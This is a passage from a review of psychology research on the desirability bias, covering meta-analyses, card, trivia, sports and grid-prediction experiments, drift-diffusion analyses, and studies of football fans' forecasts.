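Price ran two of the experiments in 2000. He divided students arbitrarily into two teams for a darts competition, and each student threw one dart while the others watched. For each round he picked one contestant from each team at random, and the onlookers stated the probability that each contestant's dart would land closer to the bull's-eye, with the two probabilities adding up to 100 percent. Students rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the opposing team did. Price's second experiment suggested that desire caused the difference, rather than some other aspect of being on a team. The effect was no larger among students who thought their team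 membership had influenced their forecasts than among those who thought it had not.

The effect sizes in Price's experiments, 1.30 and 0.67, seem more dramatic than the shifts in probability. A gap of at most 10 points can only produce a g of 1.30 if the standard deviation is below 8 points. The students must have given very similar answers, so a modest shift was large compared with the differences between them.

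Klein's dot-estimation contest produced a g of 0.71. The prize raised estimates only among people who had heard about the opening round. Krizan and Windschitl point out that Klein told participants they had already beaten the competitor whose victory would earn them the prize, which may have led them to overestimate that person's ability. This possible flaw does not easily explain the result, because it should have raised estimates whether or not participants had heard about the opening round.

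The trivia contest suggests that wanting an outcome doesn't always make people more optimistic about it. In *Team allegiance can lead to both optimistic and pessimistic predictions*, Krizan and Windschitl (2007) brought 88 psychology students to the laboratory in groups of four. The students chatted for five minutes and rated some abstract paintings. The researchers then divided each group into two teams of two, supposedly by taste in art but actually at random. Each student learned that their teammate would play someone from the other team at trivia, and that they could earn up to $8 if their team did well.

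The students saw a list of 20 possible categories. Ten looked easy, such as pop culture, and ten looked hard, such as the history of Mesopotamia. Each category would have one winner. Half of the students stated the probability that their teammate would win each category, and the other half stated the probability that the teammate's opponent would. Their average answers were:

| Categories | Teammate wins | Opponent wins |
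|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65% | 54% |
| Hard | 33% | 40% |

Since someone had to win each category, the two figures in each row should add up to about 100 percent, but they add up to 119 percent for the easy categories and 73 percent for the hard ones. Students seem to have shown what psychologists call focalism, thinking mainly about how much the person named in the question knew and too little about the rival, who would find the same category just as easy or hard.

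Wanting the teammate to win added to the problem. Students rated their teammate and the opponent as about equally knowledgeable, but their ratings of the teammate had about twice as much influence on their probabilities (average coefficients of 0.39 and 0.17). So the wish made them think more about their teammate, though not more highly, which raised their hopes when the topic looked easy and lowered them when it looked hard. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that offering people a million dollars if a Honduran won an Olympic figure-skating medal might likewise make them more pessimistic, because they would think harder about Honduras's climate and its record in the sport.

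The evidence for excess pessimism is weaker than for excess optimism, because the 7-point difference on hard categories was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), while the 11-point difference on easy ones was clearly significant. Still, the experiment shows how much a result can depend on the task. The published means and standard deviations imply that g would have been about 0.7, similar to Klein's, in a contest with only the easy categories, and about −0.4 in one with only the hard categories.

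Across all 20 categories, the students gave the teammate an average of 49 percent and the opponent 47 percent, which is not a significant difference. The meta-analysis nevertheless lists the experiment, without explanation, with a g of −0.21, which would mean the students were more pessimistic about the teammate. A value closer to the published means would raise the average effect for realistic events somewhat.

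### Does payment matter, and do the odds?

Krizan and Windschitl then checked whether the bias was smaller in experiments that paid people for accuracy or told them to be accurate. For predictions in games of chance, the odds ratio was 2.09 with such incentives and 2.31 without them. For likelihood judgments, g was −0.05 with incentives and 0.04 without. Neither difference was close to significant.

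These comparisons could have detected only a large difference. Only five samples made predictions with an accuracy incentive, and the interval for their odds ratio runs from 1.39 to 3.15, so incentives could have reduced the bias considerably or even increased it. The experiments also differed in other ways. Three of the four samples that judged likelihoods with an incentive looked at Bar-Hillel and Budescu's grids or jars, and none of the samples without an incentive did. Krizan and Windschitl warn that it would be premature to conclude that accuracy incentives make no difference.

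They also compared decks with different proportions of marked cards, again for predictions only:

| Marked cards in the deck | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.55 | 1.17 to 5.54 |
| 30% | 2.67 | 1.74 to 4.10 |
| 50% | 4.26 | 3.15 to 5.76 |
| 70% | 3.34 | 2.01 to 5.57 |
| 90% | 3.89 | 1.76 to 8.56 |

All five odds ratios are higher than the overall 2.26, partly because combining answers from decks with different proportions pulls an odds ratio toward 1. The bias was largest at 50 percent, where a prediction is a pure guess. The differences between the rows were not significant, but the test was conservative because it treated answers from the same people as if they came from different people. Krizan and Windschitl later wrote that the effect shrinks as the mix of cards becomes more uneven. The table supports that for decks with few marked cards, but the odds ratio at 90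 percent is almost as high as at 50 percent. The interval lies above 1 at every proportion, so people favored the cards they wanted even when the two kinds were not equally likely.

### What the averages leave out

Krizan and Windschitl used a fixed-effect model, which assumes that all the experiments measured one true effect and that their results differ only by chance. This assumption is reasonable for predictions in games of chance, where the results varied little more than expected by chance, but not for likelihood judgments. By a standard formula, about 72 percent of the variation among the likelihood results for games of chance, and about 79 percent among those for realistic events, cannot be explained by chance. These experiments were probably measuring different effects, in which case the intervals in the first table are too narrow.

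A rough alternative is to weight each experiment equally and treat the experiments as a sample of those that someone might have run. For likelihood judgments in games of chance, the average is still 0.01, but the interval widens to about −0.30 to 0.31. If the standard deviation is 20 points, that interval allows for an average shift of 6 points in either direction. For realistic events, the average rises from 0.20 to 0.52, with an interval of about −0.19 to 1.24. The average for realistic events is a poor guide to how far a wish would shift some other forecast, because it more than doubles when the weights change and could be zero.

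An average near zero can also result from opposite effects canceling out, as they did in the trivia contest. Someone who has bet on a game might look harder for signs that their side will win, then lower their stated estimate to protect themselves from disappointment. Krizan and Windschitl list nine ways a wish might affect a forecast. Four would only make people more hopeful, two would only make them gloomier, and three could do either. Few experiments had tested any of these directly, and Krizan and Windschitl recommend measuring how people search for and weigh evidence as well as their final forecasts.

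Nobody had yet run an experiment that varied people's wishes about a realistic event and asked them which outcome would happen. The contrast between biased predictions and nearly unbiased probability estimates therefore came entirely from games of chance, where people usually know the odds. These data alone could not show whether the same contrast would appear for a football match or an election.

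Nearly all the experiments also measured forecasts soon after creating the wish. A wish that someone has held for years can affect what they expect in more ways. Krizan and Windschitl give the example of a person whose politics determine which newspaper they subscribe to, and therefore what they learn about an election or a war. Such a person might judge the news in front of them fairly and still end up too hopeful. The review includes no evidence about such effects.

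### Weak evidence for a general bias

If wanting an outcome generally made people think it more probable, the effect should have appeared in stated probabilities across many kinds of task. In games of chance, stated probabilities showed no effect on average. For realistic events, four of the seven experiments found a significant effect, but they used very different methods and no other laboratory had repeated them. Krizan and Windschitl conclude that the evidence is strong and consistent only for predictions in games of pure chance, and that only the marked-card result had been replicated across researchers and laboratories.

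They also say they are not suggesting that the bias doesn't exist, and their data could not have shown its absence. Experiments with a few hundred people playing for small prizes cannot rule out a shift of several points, especially in people who care much more about the outcome and have less clear evidence.

No later meta-analysis of these experiments seems to have replaced this one. In 2009 Krizan and Windschitl discussed newer work without recalculating the averages, and still saw little evidence that desire itself raises likelihood judgments. *Not by desire alone*, a later paper on how people's need for consistency contributes to the bias, describes newer demonstrations as having eased the doubts raised in 2007. Mayraz's experiment with price charts is a positive result of this kind, although he asked for a future price rather than a discrete prediction or a probability. Positive results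 alone cannot settle whether desire raises likelihood judgments, because the 2007 meta-analysis already included several strong ones alongside the failures.

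## Asking who will win and asking how likely it is

In the 2007 meta-analysis, people who wanted a card predicted it more often but did not, on average, judge it more likely. Three years later, Windschitl and colleagues proposed an explanation, the biased-guessing account, in which people usually judge the odds realistically but tend to give the answer they hope is true when the choice feels arbitrary. Someone who knows that four of ten cards are blue may still predict blue, because nothing she knows rules it out on this draw. If blue would win her a dollar, she will predict it more often.

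Two rival accounts also explain the card predictions. In the biased-evaluation account, the wish makes the evidence itself look better, so that four cards out of ten seem like more when those cards pay. In the biased-threshold account, people see the evidence as it is but need less of it to predict something they want. A 40 percent chance might be enough for them to predict blue when blue wins money, but not when it loses money. The accounts differ about what should happen with other kinds of question:

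| Account | Predictions about cards | Answers to trivia questions | Likelihood judgments about cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased evaluation | biased | biased | biased |
| Biased threshold | biased | biased | unbiased |
| Biased guessing | biased | biased only if the person has no idea | unbiased |

### Whales, lions and lava lamps

To separate the accounts, Windschitl and colleagues gave 39 students 30 trivia questions with two possible answers each, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. For each question, students learned that they would win a dollar, lose a dollar or get nothing if a particular answer was correct, regardless of which answer they chose. They also earned 25 cents for each question they answered correctly. Another 15 students predicted card draws on the same terms.

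The card players predicted a card 67 percent of the time when it would win them a dollar and 41 percent of the time when it would lose them one. For trivia answers, the figures were 58 and 52 percent, not a significant difference. Windschitl and colleagues argue that a card player can comfortably say that only four cards are blue and still predict a blue one, but that it is harder to answer "whale" after saying that everything one knows points to the lion.

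If the biased-guessing account is right, the bias should return when people know nothing that favors either answer. In a further experiment with 30 students, Windschitl and colleagues replaced 12 of the questions with nearly impossible ones, such as whether Andrew Jenkins or Edward Walker invented the lava lamp. On these, students chose an answer 48 percent of the time when it would win them a dollar and 31 percent of the time when it would lose them one. When they later gave probabilities for the same answers, they said 50 percent in 71 percent of cases, so most of their answers had been guesses.

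On the ordinary questions in that experiment, the figures were 62 and 53 percent, again not a significant difference. But this 9-point gap was not significantly smaller than the 17-point gap on the impossible questions, and answers to the ordinary questions leaned toward the desired outcome in both experiments. People may therefore have a small bias even when they know a little, as the threshold account implies. The experiments are better evidence that the bias is weaker for trivia than for cards, since that difference was significant.

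### Buttons, sliders and hunches

The biased-evaluation account fails a different test. Windschitl and colleagues asked 46 students, "What is your prediction about which card was drawn?" Some clicked one of two buttons. Others moved a slider between certainty about one card and certainty about the other, with "equal chances" in the middle. If the wish had changed how students saw the evidence, it should have affected both kinds of answer, but it did not.

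The slider greatly reduced the bias across all the decks, as it did in the evenly split ones. Students with buttons chose a card 72 percent of the time when it would win them a dollar and 38 percent when it would lose them one. With the slider, the average judgments were 53 and 48 percent. But only about half of the 46 students used the slider, and their 5-point shift was close to significant (p = 0.08), so the result is a poor basis for concluding that likelihood judgments are free of bias.

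In their last experiment, Windschitl and colleagues asked 44 students to give two answers about each draw on sliders, the first a "statistical assessment" and the second a "hunch or intuition". Averaged over the decks, the published mean assessments were 50.5 percent for cards that would win a dollar and 49.7 percent for cards that would lose one, while the mean hunches were 57 and 49 percent. The instructions did not suggest that hunches should be hopeful, so the optimism came from the students. They were optimistic only about winning, though, since their hunches about losing cards were no lower than their hunches about cards with no money attached.

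This experiment supports the biased-guessing account most directly, but it may exaggerate how well people separate their wishes from their judgment. Students were told to be rational and objective in their first answer and that they could give their hunches in the second. People who state a single probability get no such instructions.

### A basketball game with ten seconds left

In all these card experiments, students knew the mix of cards and could repeat it when asked how likely an outcome was. That might be the only reason their wishes had so little effect on their answers. Park, Windschitl and colleagues (2022) removed this shortcut in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments* by using real sporting contests.

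In the main basketball study, 269 students watched about six minutes of a women's college game from 2010. A coin toss had assigned each student to the red team or the white team, and students would get a candy bar if their team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball but trailed by one point.

Park and colleagues then asked some students which team they thought would win and the others which team was more likely to win. Both groups could answer only red or white. The two questions are logically almost the same, since anyone who thinks red is more likely to win should also predict that red will win. Yet 75.4 percent of the students asked which team would win named their own, compared with only 48.9 percent of those asked which team was more likely to win.

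The breakdown by team shows where this difference came from:

| Question | Students assigned to red who chose red | Students assigned to white who chose red |
|---|---|---|
| Which team will win? | 76.3% | 25.9% |
| Which team is more likely to win? | 70.5% | 68.9% |

When asked which team was more likely to win, about 70 percent of students chose red, the team in the lead, whichever team they wanted to win. Red's supporters answered much the same way when asked to predict the winner, but about 74 percent of white's supporters predicted that white would win. Among white's supporters who were asked about likelihood instead, only 31 percent judged white more likely to win. These percentages imply an odds ratio of about 1.1 for likelihood judgments and about 9 for predictions, far above the average of 2.26 in games of chance.

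Red was ahead, so its supporters could follow both the evidence and their wishes by choosing red. For white's supporters the two conflicted, and their answer depended on whether they were asked who would win or how likely a win was. Some may have predicted a white win out of loyalty, since picking the other team can feel like deserting your own. The candy bar depended on the result of the game, not on the forecast, so a loyal answer did not reduce their chance of getting it.

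### Does a "prediction" invite a hunch?

The original biased-guessing account attributed the gap between predictions and likelihood judgments to the form of the answer. Choosing between two options can feel like guessing, while giving a percentage or moving a slider requires an estimate. The basketball result does not fit this explanation, because both groups chose between two options but only one group was biased. Park and colleagues therefore revised the account, proposing that people think they can rely partly on a hunch when asked for a prediction, but should assess the evidence when asked about likelihood.

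In a test of this idea, 101 people online imagined a coworker asking about a close football game. They rated whether the coworker wanted an assessment or a hunch, using a five-point scale on which higher numbers meant a hunch. The average was 3.34 when the coworker asked which team would win and 2.88 when the coworker asked which was more likely to win. In a follow-up, people read about someone who said that the evidence favored one team and then picked the other. Participants found this less illogical when he predicted that the other team would win than when he called that team more likely to win.

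Half a point on a five-point scale is a small difference to explain such a large gap in the basketball study. Another of the paper's results also counts against the explanation. The likelihood question had asked for students' "best assessment", but the prediction question had not. To check whether this phrase mattered, Park and colleagues asked 53 more students to predict the winner and give their "best assessment", and 77.3 percent still predicted that their own team would win. If predictions are biased because they seem to invite a hunch, explicitly asking for an assessment should have weakened the bias.

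The earlier slider experiment is also hard to reconcile with the revised account, because the slider removed most of the bias even though everyone was asked for a "prediction". In the basketball study, changing the wording of the question was enough to reduce the bias. Perhaps any clear reference to likelihood makes people think about the odds, whether it is in the question or on the scale, as with the slider's "equal chances". Neither experiment tested this directly.

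### The runner in second place

Park and colleagues repeated the comparison with an endurance obstacle race. They randomly assigned 331 students to one of the two leading athletes, Hobie Call or Cody Moat, and analyzed the answers of the 314 who later remembered which athlete was theirs. If their athlete won, students would rate pictures of winning athletes or animal memes. If he lost, they would have to write about a time they had lost something. The students then looked at a series of still images from the race, all showing Hobie with a narrow lead.

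This time there were three groups. One predicted the winner, another chose which athlete was more likely to win, and a third answered the likelihood question on a six-point scale that ran from "much more likely" for Hobie to "much more likely" for Cody. To compare the groups, Park and colleagues counted which half of the scale each answer fell in. The last column gives the odds ratios that the percentages imply:

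| Question | Hobie's supporters who chose Hobie | Cody's supporters who chose Hobie | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will win? | 82.6% | 17.7% | 22 |
| Who is more likely to win? (two options) | 84.7% | 55.8% | 4.4 |
| Who is more likely to win? (six-point scale) | 84.2% | 60.0% | 3.6 |

As in the basketball game, the form of the question affected only supporters of the side that was behind. Park and colleagues had predicted this. Using a six-point scale instead of two options made no significant difference, which again suggests that a finer scale is not why likelihood judgments are less biased.

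Unlike in the basketball game, likelihood judgments were clearly biased. When given two options, about 44 percent of Cody's supporters judged him more likely to win, compared with 15 percent of Hobie's supporters. This effect is large by the usual convention, and larger than the average effect on predictions in games of chance. Park and colleagues also asked for percentages after the main question, and these were significantly higher for the athlete students wanted to win. In the basketball study, a similar pair of numerical questions had shown no significant bias. The percentages are weaker evidence than the main answers, because a student who has just predicted a win for Cody may want to give a number that agrees.

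Part of this bias may come from attention instead of desire, as in the World Cup studies, because each student had one athlete to follow. But attention does not easily explain why the bias was so much larger for predictions, since both groups had an athlete to follow. Park and colleagues suggest another reason the race and the game gave different results. They told students in the race study beforehand that they would make a prediction, which may have led the students to view the race in a more partisan way from the start, but gave no such warning before the basketball game.

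Another study, with 354 people, tested whether the word "more" in the likelihood questions had made people compare the two athletes more carefully. Everyone supported Cody. When asked who would win, 66 percent chose him, but only 41 percent did when asked who was "more likely" to win. When the question said only "likely", the figures were 44 percent with two options and 42 percent with a scale, so the word "more" evidently did not cause the lower figures.

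Asking about likelihood therefore reduces wishful answers, but it may not reveal how people will act. In the basketball study, Park and colleagues included an exploratory measure of what students chose to do, adapted from earlier work in which people often prepared as if the outcome they wanted would happen. Students' choices followed the pattern of their predictions very closely. If this holds more generally, a person might give a sober probability and still plan for the outcome they hope for. Predictions and probabilities can also conflict in professional work, as when oil-well forecasters predict success for wells that they think will probably fail.

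### Races and robots: chance mixed with ignorance

Psychologists distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, as in a card draw, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the answer, as in a trivia question. Most forecasts outside the laboratory involve both. Someone predicting a baseball game, for example, does not know exactly how good the teams are and cannot foresee a lucky bounce. The biased-guessing account implies that chance should increase the bias, because if the weaker side can win by luck, people can pick it without contradicting what they know.

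Windschitl, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *The desirability bias in predictions under aleatory and epistemic uncertainty*, tested this with toy cars. They randomly assigned 53 students to a blue or yellow team of cars, and students earned points toward a snack whenever one of their cars won. Before each race, students could handle the two cars but not roll them. In some pairs one car looked faster, for example because it was newer or heavier, and in others the two were evenly matched. Each pair raced once on smooth tracks and once on a board full of bumps and posts, where the result depended more on luck. The slower-looking car won 4 percent of the mismatched races on the smooth tracks and 18 percent on the board.

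Students tended to predict that their own team's car would win, mostly when the two cars looked equally fast. In evenly matched pairs, students on the yellow team predicted a yellow win 75 percent of the time, and students on the blue team did so 43 percent of the time. When the blue car looked faster, the figures were 10 and 2 percent. When the yellow car looked faster, they were 85 and 83 percent, not a significant difference.

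Adding chance did not have the expected effect. Averaged over all pairs, the bias was about 16 percentage points on the rough board and 12 on the smooth tracks, which was not a significant difference. Windschitl and colleagues wondered whether students saw the bumps mainly as a threat to their own car, which would cancel out any extra optimism. They added many more obstacles, but the bias did not shrink. In another experiment, it made no difference whether a sign over the board said "Opportunity Parkway", with a rainbow and a pot of gold, or "Hazard Parkway", with a skull and crossbones.

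Finally, 256 people played an online game in which two robots, Zuli and Remi, each brought back a grid of 400 colored squares. The robot with more squares of a certain color won. Each participant supported one robot and had to find a spelling mistake whenever it lost. Participants saw both grids for four seconds and then predicted the winner. For some, the whole grid counted, so the only uncertainty came from not having time to count the squares. For others, the computer randomly picked one of eight sections to count, which added luck.

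Here chance did increase the bias, from about 13 to 20 percentage points, but the effect of chance was not significant across all the experiments with cars and robots. The bias was large (d = 1.11, a measure similar to Hedges's g), and it was larger when the evidence was evenly balanced.

These results considerably limit what the biased-guessing account can explain. The smooth tracks and the fully counted grids involved little or no luck, and people still favored the side they wanted. Windschitl and colleagues accept that wishful predictions do not require chance, although they think chance may still lead people to guess in card games, where nothing else determines the outcome. The threshold account explains the new results more easily. If people need slightly less evidence to predict what they want, their answers will change mostly when the evidence is close to balanced, whether or not luck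 is involved. But the threshold account does not explain why the bias was so weak for ordinary trivia questions.

### How people take in the evidence

A prediction alone cannot show whether someone needed less evidence or saw the evidence differently, but the time they took to answer can help. Psychologists often use the drift-diffusion model to analyze answers and response times together. *The Drift Diffusion Model* (Krajbich, 2026) compares the model to a tug-of-war. In the model, a person choosing between two answers takes in many small, unreliable pieces of evidence and keeps a running total of how far they favor one answer over the other. When the total reaches a boundary on either side, the person gives that answer. The drift rate is the average push that the evidence gives the total.

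For example, suppose someone looks at a grid that is half red and half blue. Each glance moves her total one step toward red or one step toward blue, and she answers when she is five steps from zero in either direction. If she starts at zero and half of her glances favor red, she will say "red" half of the time. A wish for red could change this in two ways:

- **She starts one step closer to red.** She now needs less evidence to say "red", and she will say it 60 percent of the time.
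- **Her glances favor red 52 percent of the time instead of 50.** She starts at zero and needs as much evidence as before, but she will again say "red" about 60 percent of the time.

The two possibilities lead to the same share of red answers but different response times. A head start mostly affects quick answers, given before much evidence has come in, and hardly affects slow ones, while a tilt in her glances affects both equally. Researchers can therefore estimate how much each contributes by fitting the model to many answers.

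Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019) found both in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*. In a game, 84 people watched televisions and telephones pass on a conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a television factory or a telephone factory. Each factory also made some of the other product. The players had "invested" in one kind of factory, so they gained points if they were in it and lost points if they weren't, whatever they answered. They also earned points for correct answers and could watch for as long as they liked.

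Participants mistook 31 percent of the unwanted factories for the wanted kind, and 25 percent of the wanted factories for the unwanted kind. They also watched fewer items before giving the answer they wanted. In the model, their starting point was slightly closer to that answer, at 0.512 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral. The evidence also moved them toward the wanted answer more than it should have. This second bias appeared in 87 percent of participants, and the biased starting point in 62 percent. A second experiment with 92 people gave the same results.

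These participants judged a present fact, but *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions* (Strueder, Park and colleagues, 2026) applied the model to forecasts. In the study, 147 people saw grids with varying proportions of two colors and predicted the color of a randomly selected square. Some colors were more desirable than others. Participants needed less evidence to predict a color they wanted, as the threshold account implies. They also more readily took what they saw as support for that color, as the biased-evaluation account implies. The biased-guessing account had seemed to rule out this second effect.

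This kind of tilt should be harder to correct than a head start. Gesiarz and colleagues point out that more evidence gradually outweighs a head start, while someone who reads each new piece too favorably can become more biased as she goes on. But in the three studies of *Optimistic Predictions Under Uncertainty*, longer searches went with less bias. Some participants saw a whole grid at once, while others uncovered its squares themselves. Those who searched looked more for evidence linked to the color they wanted, yet their predictions were no more biased overall than those of people who saw everything. People may stop early when the first squares please them and carry on when they don't, so those who searched longest may have seen the most unwelcome evidence. The result therefore doesn't show that searching reduces wishful thinking.

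### Are only guesses biased?

If Strueder and colleagues are right that wishes bias how people take in evidence, the bias begins before anyone guesses. It should then affect stated probabilities as well, because a person who sees more red in a grid than there is should overestimate the chance of drawing red. This would undermine the view that people judge the odds fairly and let their wishes influence an answer only when it feels arbitrary.

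But Strueder and colleagues measured only predictions. Bar-Hillel and Budescu asked for probabilities with similar grids and found no wishful bias, though their small experiments could have missed a slight tilt. In the example above, a shift from 50 to 52 percent in a person's glances raised her red answers from 50 to 60 percent. So a tilt that is barely noticeable in probability estimates might still have an obvious effect on predictions.

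The tilt may also come from an urge to give a particular answer rather than a change in what people see. The drift rate measures whatever steadily pushes a person toward an answer, so someone who sees the grid accurately but feels a constant urge to say "red" would have a higher drift rate too. That urge might disappear if she had to give a percentage instead.

It is also possible that people take in evidence in a partisan way only when they expect to make a prediction. Likelihood judgments were unbiased among the students who watched the basketball game, who did not know what they would be asked, but biased among those who followed the endurance race, who expected to make a prediction. The two studies differed in too many other ways to show whether this expectation caused the bias. A better test would show everyone the same grids with the same prizes, tell half of them in advance that they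 will name a color and the other half that they will give a percentage, and then ask everyone for a percentage.

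## Football fans who are paid to be accurate

Most of the experiments described so far gave people a small, new reason to want an outcome, such as a dollar, a candy bar or a lottery ticket. Sports fans already want their team to win, and many have since childhood. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, suspected that laboratory studies had found so little bias because their prizes were too small to make anyone care. They followed fans of American professional football through a season to test whether a strong wish biases forecasts and whether the bias persists through months of results.

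### A season of forecasts

Before each week of the 17-week 2008 season, fans predicted which team would win each Sunday and Monday game and by how many points. Of the 728 fans who began, Massey and colleagues analyzed the 386 who completed at least 14 weekly surveys. The dropouts are unlikely to have distorted the results, since they had picked their favorite teams to win about as often as the fans who stayed.

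Fans could earn up to $3.50 a week, minus 25 cents for each point of average error in their predicted margins. The best forecaster each week also won $50. The regular payment gave fans little reason to be careful about any one game. Suppose a fan expected her team to lose by two points but wrote that it would win by three. Her error on that game would grow by at most five points. Averaged over the 14 or 15 games in a typical week, that would cost her at most about 9 cents.

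To measure optimism, Massey and colleagues compared how often fans picked their favorite team with how often they picked other teams. Fans picked their favorite teams in 69 percent of games and other teams in about 50 percent. The favorite teams won exactly half of their games. In a 2010 draft, Massey and colleagues reported that the share of fans picking their favorite team was 77 percent in the first week, fell to 63 percent in midseason and rose to about 70 percent by the end. The bias was statistically significant in every week.

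Fans' picks for their favorite team's games became more accurate as the season went on, while their picks for other games did not. A fan can get better at telling which games her team will probably lose and still pick it too often overall. The margins that fans predicted did not become more accurate.

### Tying the optimism to desire

Fans might pick their favorite team more often because it is good, or because they know it well. Massey and colleagues therefore controlled for the point spread (the bookmakers' forecast of the margin), the actual result, the team's record, its market-estimated chance of reaching the championship game, and whether it was playing at home. They also controlled for how much fans said they knew about each team and how much of its previous game they had watched. Being a fan's favorite raised a team's chance of being picked by 19 percentage points before these controls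 and by 16 points after them.

Massey and colleagues ran three further tests. Two used differences in how much fans liked a team or wanted it to win, and the last used how close the game was expected to be:

- **Liking for every team.** Before the season, fans rated how much they liked each team. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a 4-point rise in the chance of picking that team.
- **Desire for a particular win.** Half of the fans rated each week how badly they wanted their favorite to win its next game. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a 5-point rise.
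- **Closeness of the game.** The extra support for favorites was largest when the bookmakers expected a close game, which leaves the most room for wishful reading of the evidence.

The weekly ratings seem the most persuasive, because a fan's history with a team stays the same from week to week while the importance of a win changes. But fans gave these ratings after making their picks, so a fan who had just predicted a win may have reported wanting it more. The analysis also did not separate changes in one fan's desire from differences between keen and casual fans, who may differ in other ways.

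### Fifty dollars for one correct pick

Fans could still have been picking their teams out of loyalty, without believing the picks. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, tried to discourage this by rewarding correct picks. In the second week of the 2010 season, they asked 770 fans to pick the winner of a single game. About half were partisans, whose game involved their favorite team. The rest were neutrals, whose game involved neither their favorite nor their least favorite team. They randomly assigned each fan to be promised either a $5 or a $50 gift certificate for a correct pick, and had everyone type out the promise to make sure they understood it.

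With $5 at stake, 81.0 percent of partisans picked their own team, compared with 75.7 percent when $50 was at stake. The difference was not statistically significant, but with about 200 partisans in each group, the true reduction could be as large as 13 points.

According to the point spread, slightly more than half of the partisans supported the better team in their game, so they had good reason to pick it. Simmons and Massey therefore compared partisans with neutrals. The odds of picking the better team were about 4.5 times as high among its own fans as among neutrals, and about 4.9 times as high among neutrals as among the weaker team's fans. Together with the overall figures, these ratios imply that roughly 94 percent of the better team's fans picked it, as did 76 percent of neutrals and 40 percent of the weaker team's fans.

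Multiplying the two ratios gives an odds ratio of about 22 between people who wanted the better team to win and people who wanted it to lose. That is far above the average of 2.26 for games of chance, but about the same as in the obstacle race, where students had been randomly assigned an athlete minutes earlier. The contests differ too much for a close comparison, but the race is evidence that a wish can cause an effect this large without being old or strong.

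Simmons and Massey recognized that a fan might stay loyal at $50 and give in at $500. So they also looked separately at 313 "true believers", who met four conditions:

- They gave the team they had picked a better than 50 percent chance.
- They said they would be more surprised if it lost than if it won.
- They rated themselves "extremely motivated" to be accurate.
- They said they genuinely believed their pick.

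The bias was smaller in this group but still clear, even with $50 at stake. Simmons and Massey conclude that the optimism is real, though they accept that a small share of fans probably picked teams they did not fully believe would win.

### What a loyal pick costs

A fan who picks her own team out of loyalty can give up much less than the $50 reward. If she thinks her team has a 45 percent chance of winning, picking it earns her $22.50 on average and picking the opponent earns $27.50, so loyalty costs her $5. With the smaller reward, it costs 50 cents.

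Many fans will give up about that much to avoid betting against their team. *Betting Your Favorite to Win* (2016) describes studies in which people could bet against teams and presidential candidates they supported. In two of them, more than 45 percent of college sports fans turned down a free bet that would have paid them a real $5 if their team lost. Optimism doesn't explain this well, because even a fan who is 90 percent sure of a win gives up 50 cents on average by refusing. The paper attributes the refusals to identity, since betting against one's team feels like a betrayal. People were more willing to make such bets when the rewards were larger, so $50 should have discouraged some loyal picks, but probably not all.

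The true believers' answers are weaker evidence because they gave them after picking a team. Someone who has just picked her team out of loyalty may also say she believes in it.

Massey and colleagues had already recognized that larger payments could not settle whether fans pick their teams out of loyalty. If the bias survived, a critic could say that the payments were still too small. If it shrank, some fans might have picked the opponent so that a loss would at least earn them money. The researchers answer the loyalty objection with the pattern of picks instead. To explain that pattern, loyalty would have to extend to teams that a fan merely likes, vary with how much she wants each win, and disappear when her team is very likely or very unlikely to win. They think desire explains the pattern more simply.

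The argument about close games is weaker than the other two. Favoring her own team costs a fan the least money when the teams are evenly matched, so a fan who cares about both money and loyalty would also favor her team most in close games. Massey and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that the bias appeared at every level of a team's chances, which is hard to reconcile with its disappearing at the extremes.

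### What fans know about their teams

Simmons and Massey randomized the payment but not which team each fan preferred, so their experiment can show how money affects the bias but not that desire causes it. Windschitl and colleagues class the season-long study as correlational for the same reason, and point out that people who strongly prefer a team also know more about it.

Massey and colleagues controlled for how much fans knew and watched, but not for what they had heard. A fan in Cincinnati may read every day about how well the local players are training and nothing about the players in Houston. She could then overrate Cincinnati even if she weighed everything she read fairly and did not care who won.

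Love, Kopeć and Guest (2015), in *Optimism Bias in Fans and Sports Reporters*, asked 1,116 football fans how many of its 16 games their favorite team would win the next season, and how many their least favorite team would win. The 32 teams must average 8 wins, because every win is another team's loss. Fans forecast 9.59 wins for favorite teams and 6.10 for disliked ones. Attention alone cannot explain the gap, since both questions drew attention to a single team.

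Fans' optimism may come partly from what they hear about their team. Before the 2014 season, the sports network ESPN published forecasts by 32 reporters, each assigned to cover one team. The reporters predicted an average of 8.93 wins. That is 0.93 above 8, more than half the excess in fans' forecasts for their favorite teams. If the reporters were not fans, following a team closely can produce considerable optimism without a lifelong attachment. But they may have grown fond of the teams they covered, so the comparison does not show how much of the fans' optimism came from desire.

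### Picks, margins and probabilities

The figures from the season-long study and the $50 experiment mostly describe discrete predictions. Massey and colleagues never asked for a probability. They report that the links between desire and optimism also held for numerical predictions of the margin, but they do not give the size of the bias in points. The margins also depend on the picks, because a fan who picks her team to win has to predict a margin in its favor.

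A chart in their paper plots the share of fans who picked a team, not the chance that fans gave it. But they describe the results as probabilities, writing that for fans, events with a 30 percent chance "become 50/50 propositions" and events with a 50 percent chance become 70 percent likely. This makes the bias sound like a large error in probability.

A small shift in belief can produce a large shift in picks. Suppose that in an even game, fans' estimates of their team's chance of winning follow a bell curve around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Half of them will pick their team. If wishful thinking raises every estimate by 5 points, about 69 percent will. A 20-point bias in picks could therefore reflect a bias of only 5 points in fans' estimates, or no bias in them if the extra picks come from loyalty.

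Simmons and Massey asked people to estimate a probability of winning, but only for the team they had picked. The averages were similar in every group, between 69 and 75 percent. Some fans of weaker teams had picked the opponent, so we can't tell from these averages what chance fans gave their own teams. A proper test would be to ask partisans and neutrals how likely the same team is to win.

The season forecasts that Love and colleagues collected come closer to this. A forecast of 9.59 wins in 16 games amounts to an average chance of 60 percent per game, which is 10 points too high. But fans received 25 cents whatever they answered, so they had no financial reason to separate their expectations from their hopes.

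### When the question order matters

*Not by desire alone* describes a baseball experiment that measured the bias in percentage points and tested one possible cause, people's wish to keep their beliefs consistent. A fan who has just said she wants her team to win may feel some pressure to forecast a win.

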